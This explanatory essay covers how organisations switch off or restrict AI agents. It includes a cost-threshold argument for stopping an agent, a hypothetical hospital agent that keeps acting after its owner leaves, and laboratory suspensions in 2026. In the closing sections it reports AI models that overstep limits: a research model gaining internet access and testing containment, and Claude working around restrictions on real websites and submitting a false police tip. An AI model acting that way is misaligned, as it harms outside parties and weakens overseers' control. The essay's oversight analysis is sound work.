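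Former employees who still have access to a company's systems have done serious damage. According to the US Department of Justice, an engineer who resigned from the technology company Cisco in April 2018 entered its cloud systems about five months later and deleted 456 virtual machines, which shut down more than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million. This is a single prosecution, so it doesn't show how often companies leave access open.

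An AI agent can cause this kind of trouble without any ill intent. If its owner has left her job, it may keep following her last instructions, for example by reordering a drug that the wards no longer use, and send its error messages to a mailbox that nobody reads.

A named owner for each agent would help, provided the organisation names a new one when the current one leaves. An expiry date is a useful backup, because the agent then stops unless somebody asks to keep it. The hospital would need to warn the people who rely on the agent beforehand, or they may not find out it has stopped until the stockroom is empty.

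### When work stops without the agent

Managers may know which agent to switch off but hesitate because they need it. The Dutch government had this problem with DigiNotar, whose certificates it kept using for weeks after it had stopped trusting the company.

Suppose switching off the hospital's agent for a day costs *C*, and letting it continue would cost *H* if it really is misusing its access. If managers think the probability of misuse is *p*, they lose *pH* on average by waiting. They should therefore switch it off when

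*p* > *C*/*H*

If stopping the agent costs $30,000 and misuse would cost $200,000, the organisation should act once it thinks misuse is more than 15% likely. If trained staff could take over the orders, so that stopping cost only $5,000, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. A fallback therefore justifies acting on much weaker suspicions, which is a practical reason for the independent backups and rehearsals that Sienicki and Sienicki recommend. However, staff have to spend time practising work that the agent normally does.

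The hospital could also withdraw only part of the agent's authority, for example by letting it draft orders while a clerk checked and sent them. This would keep supplies moving at a lower *C*, but only if the clerk had time to read the orders properly.

Few companies have publicly described what happened when they tried to remove an AI agent. A related case, about restoring jobs rather than removing a bot, comes from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. In August it reversed the cuts and apologised. The staff's union said that calls had been increasing and that the bank had asked team leaders to answer phones. Because the bank changed its mind within weeks, the people who knew the work were still available. If it had waited a year, it would probably have had to recruit and train replacements.

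### Two laboratory suspensions

OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew access from their own models in autumn 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training then resumed without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its strongest models now continually test the containment. The company had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

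Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic couldn't make up for that delay by cutting off access quickly once it knew.

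Both withdrawals stopped the activity the companies meant to stop, though the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Neither appears to have published what it lost through its suspension. OpenAI lost about eleven days of training and evaluation on its most capable models, less whatever other work its staff and computers could do in that time. Anthropic's tests became somewhat less realistic, because a test without live internet access can't show directly how a model behaves on real websites.

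The companies were also unusually well placed to act, because each owned the models and ran the research, and so needed nobody else's agreement to stop. The suspensions covered internal work, and customers could keep using the public products.
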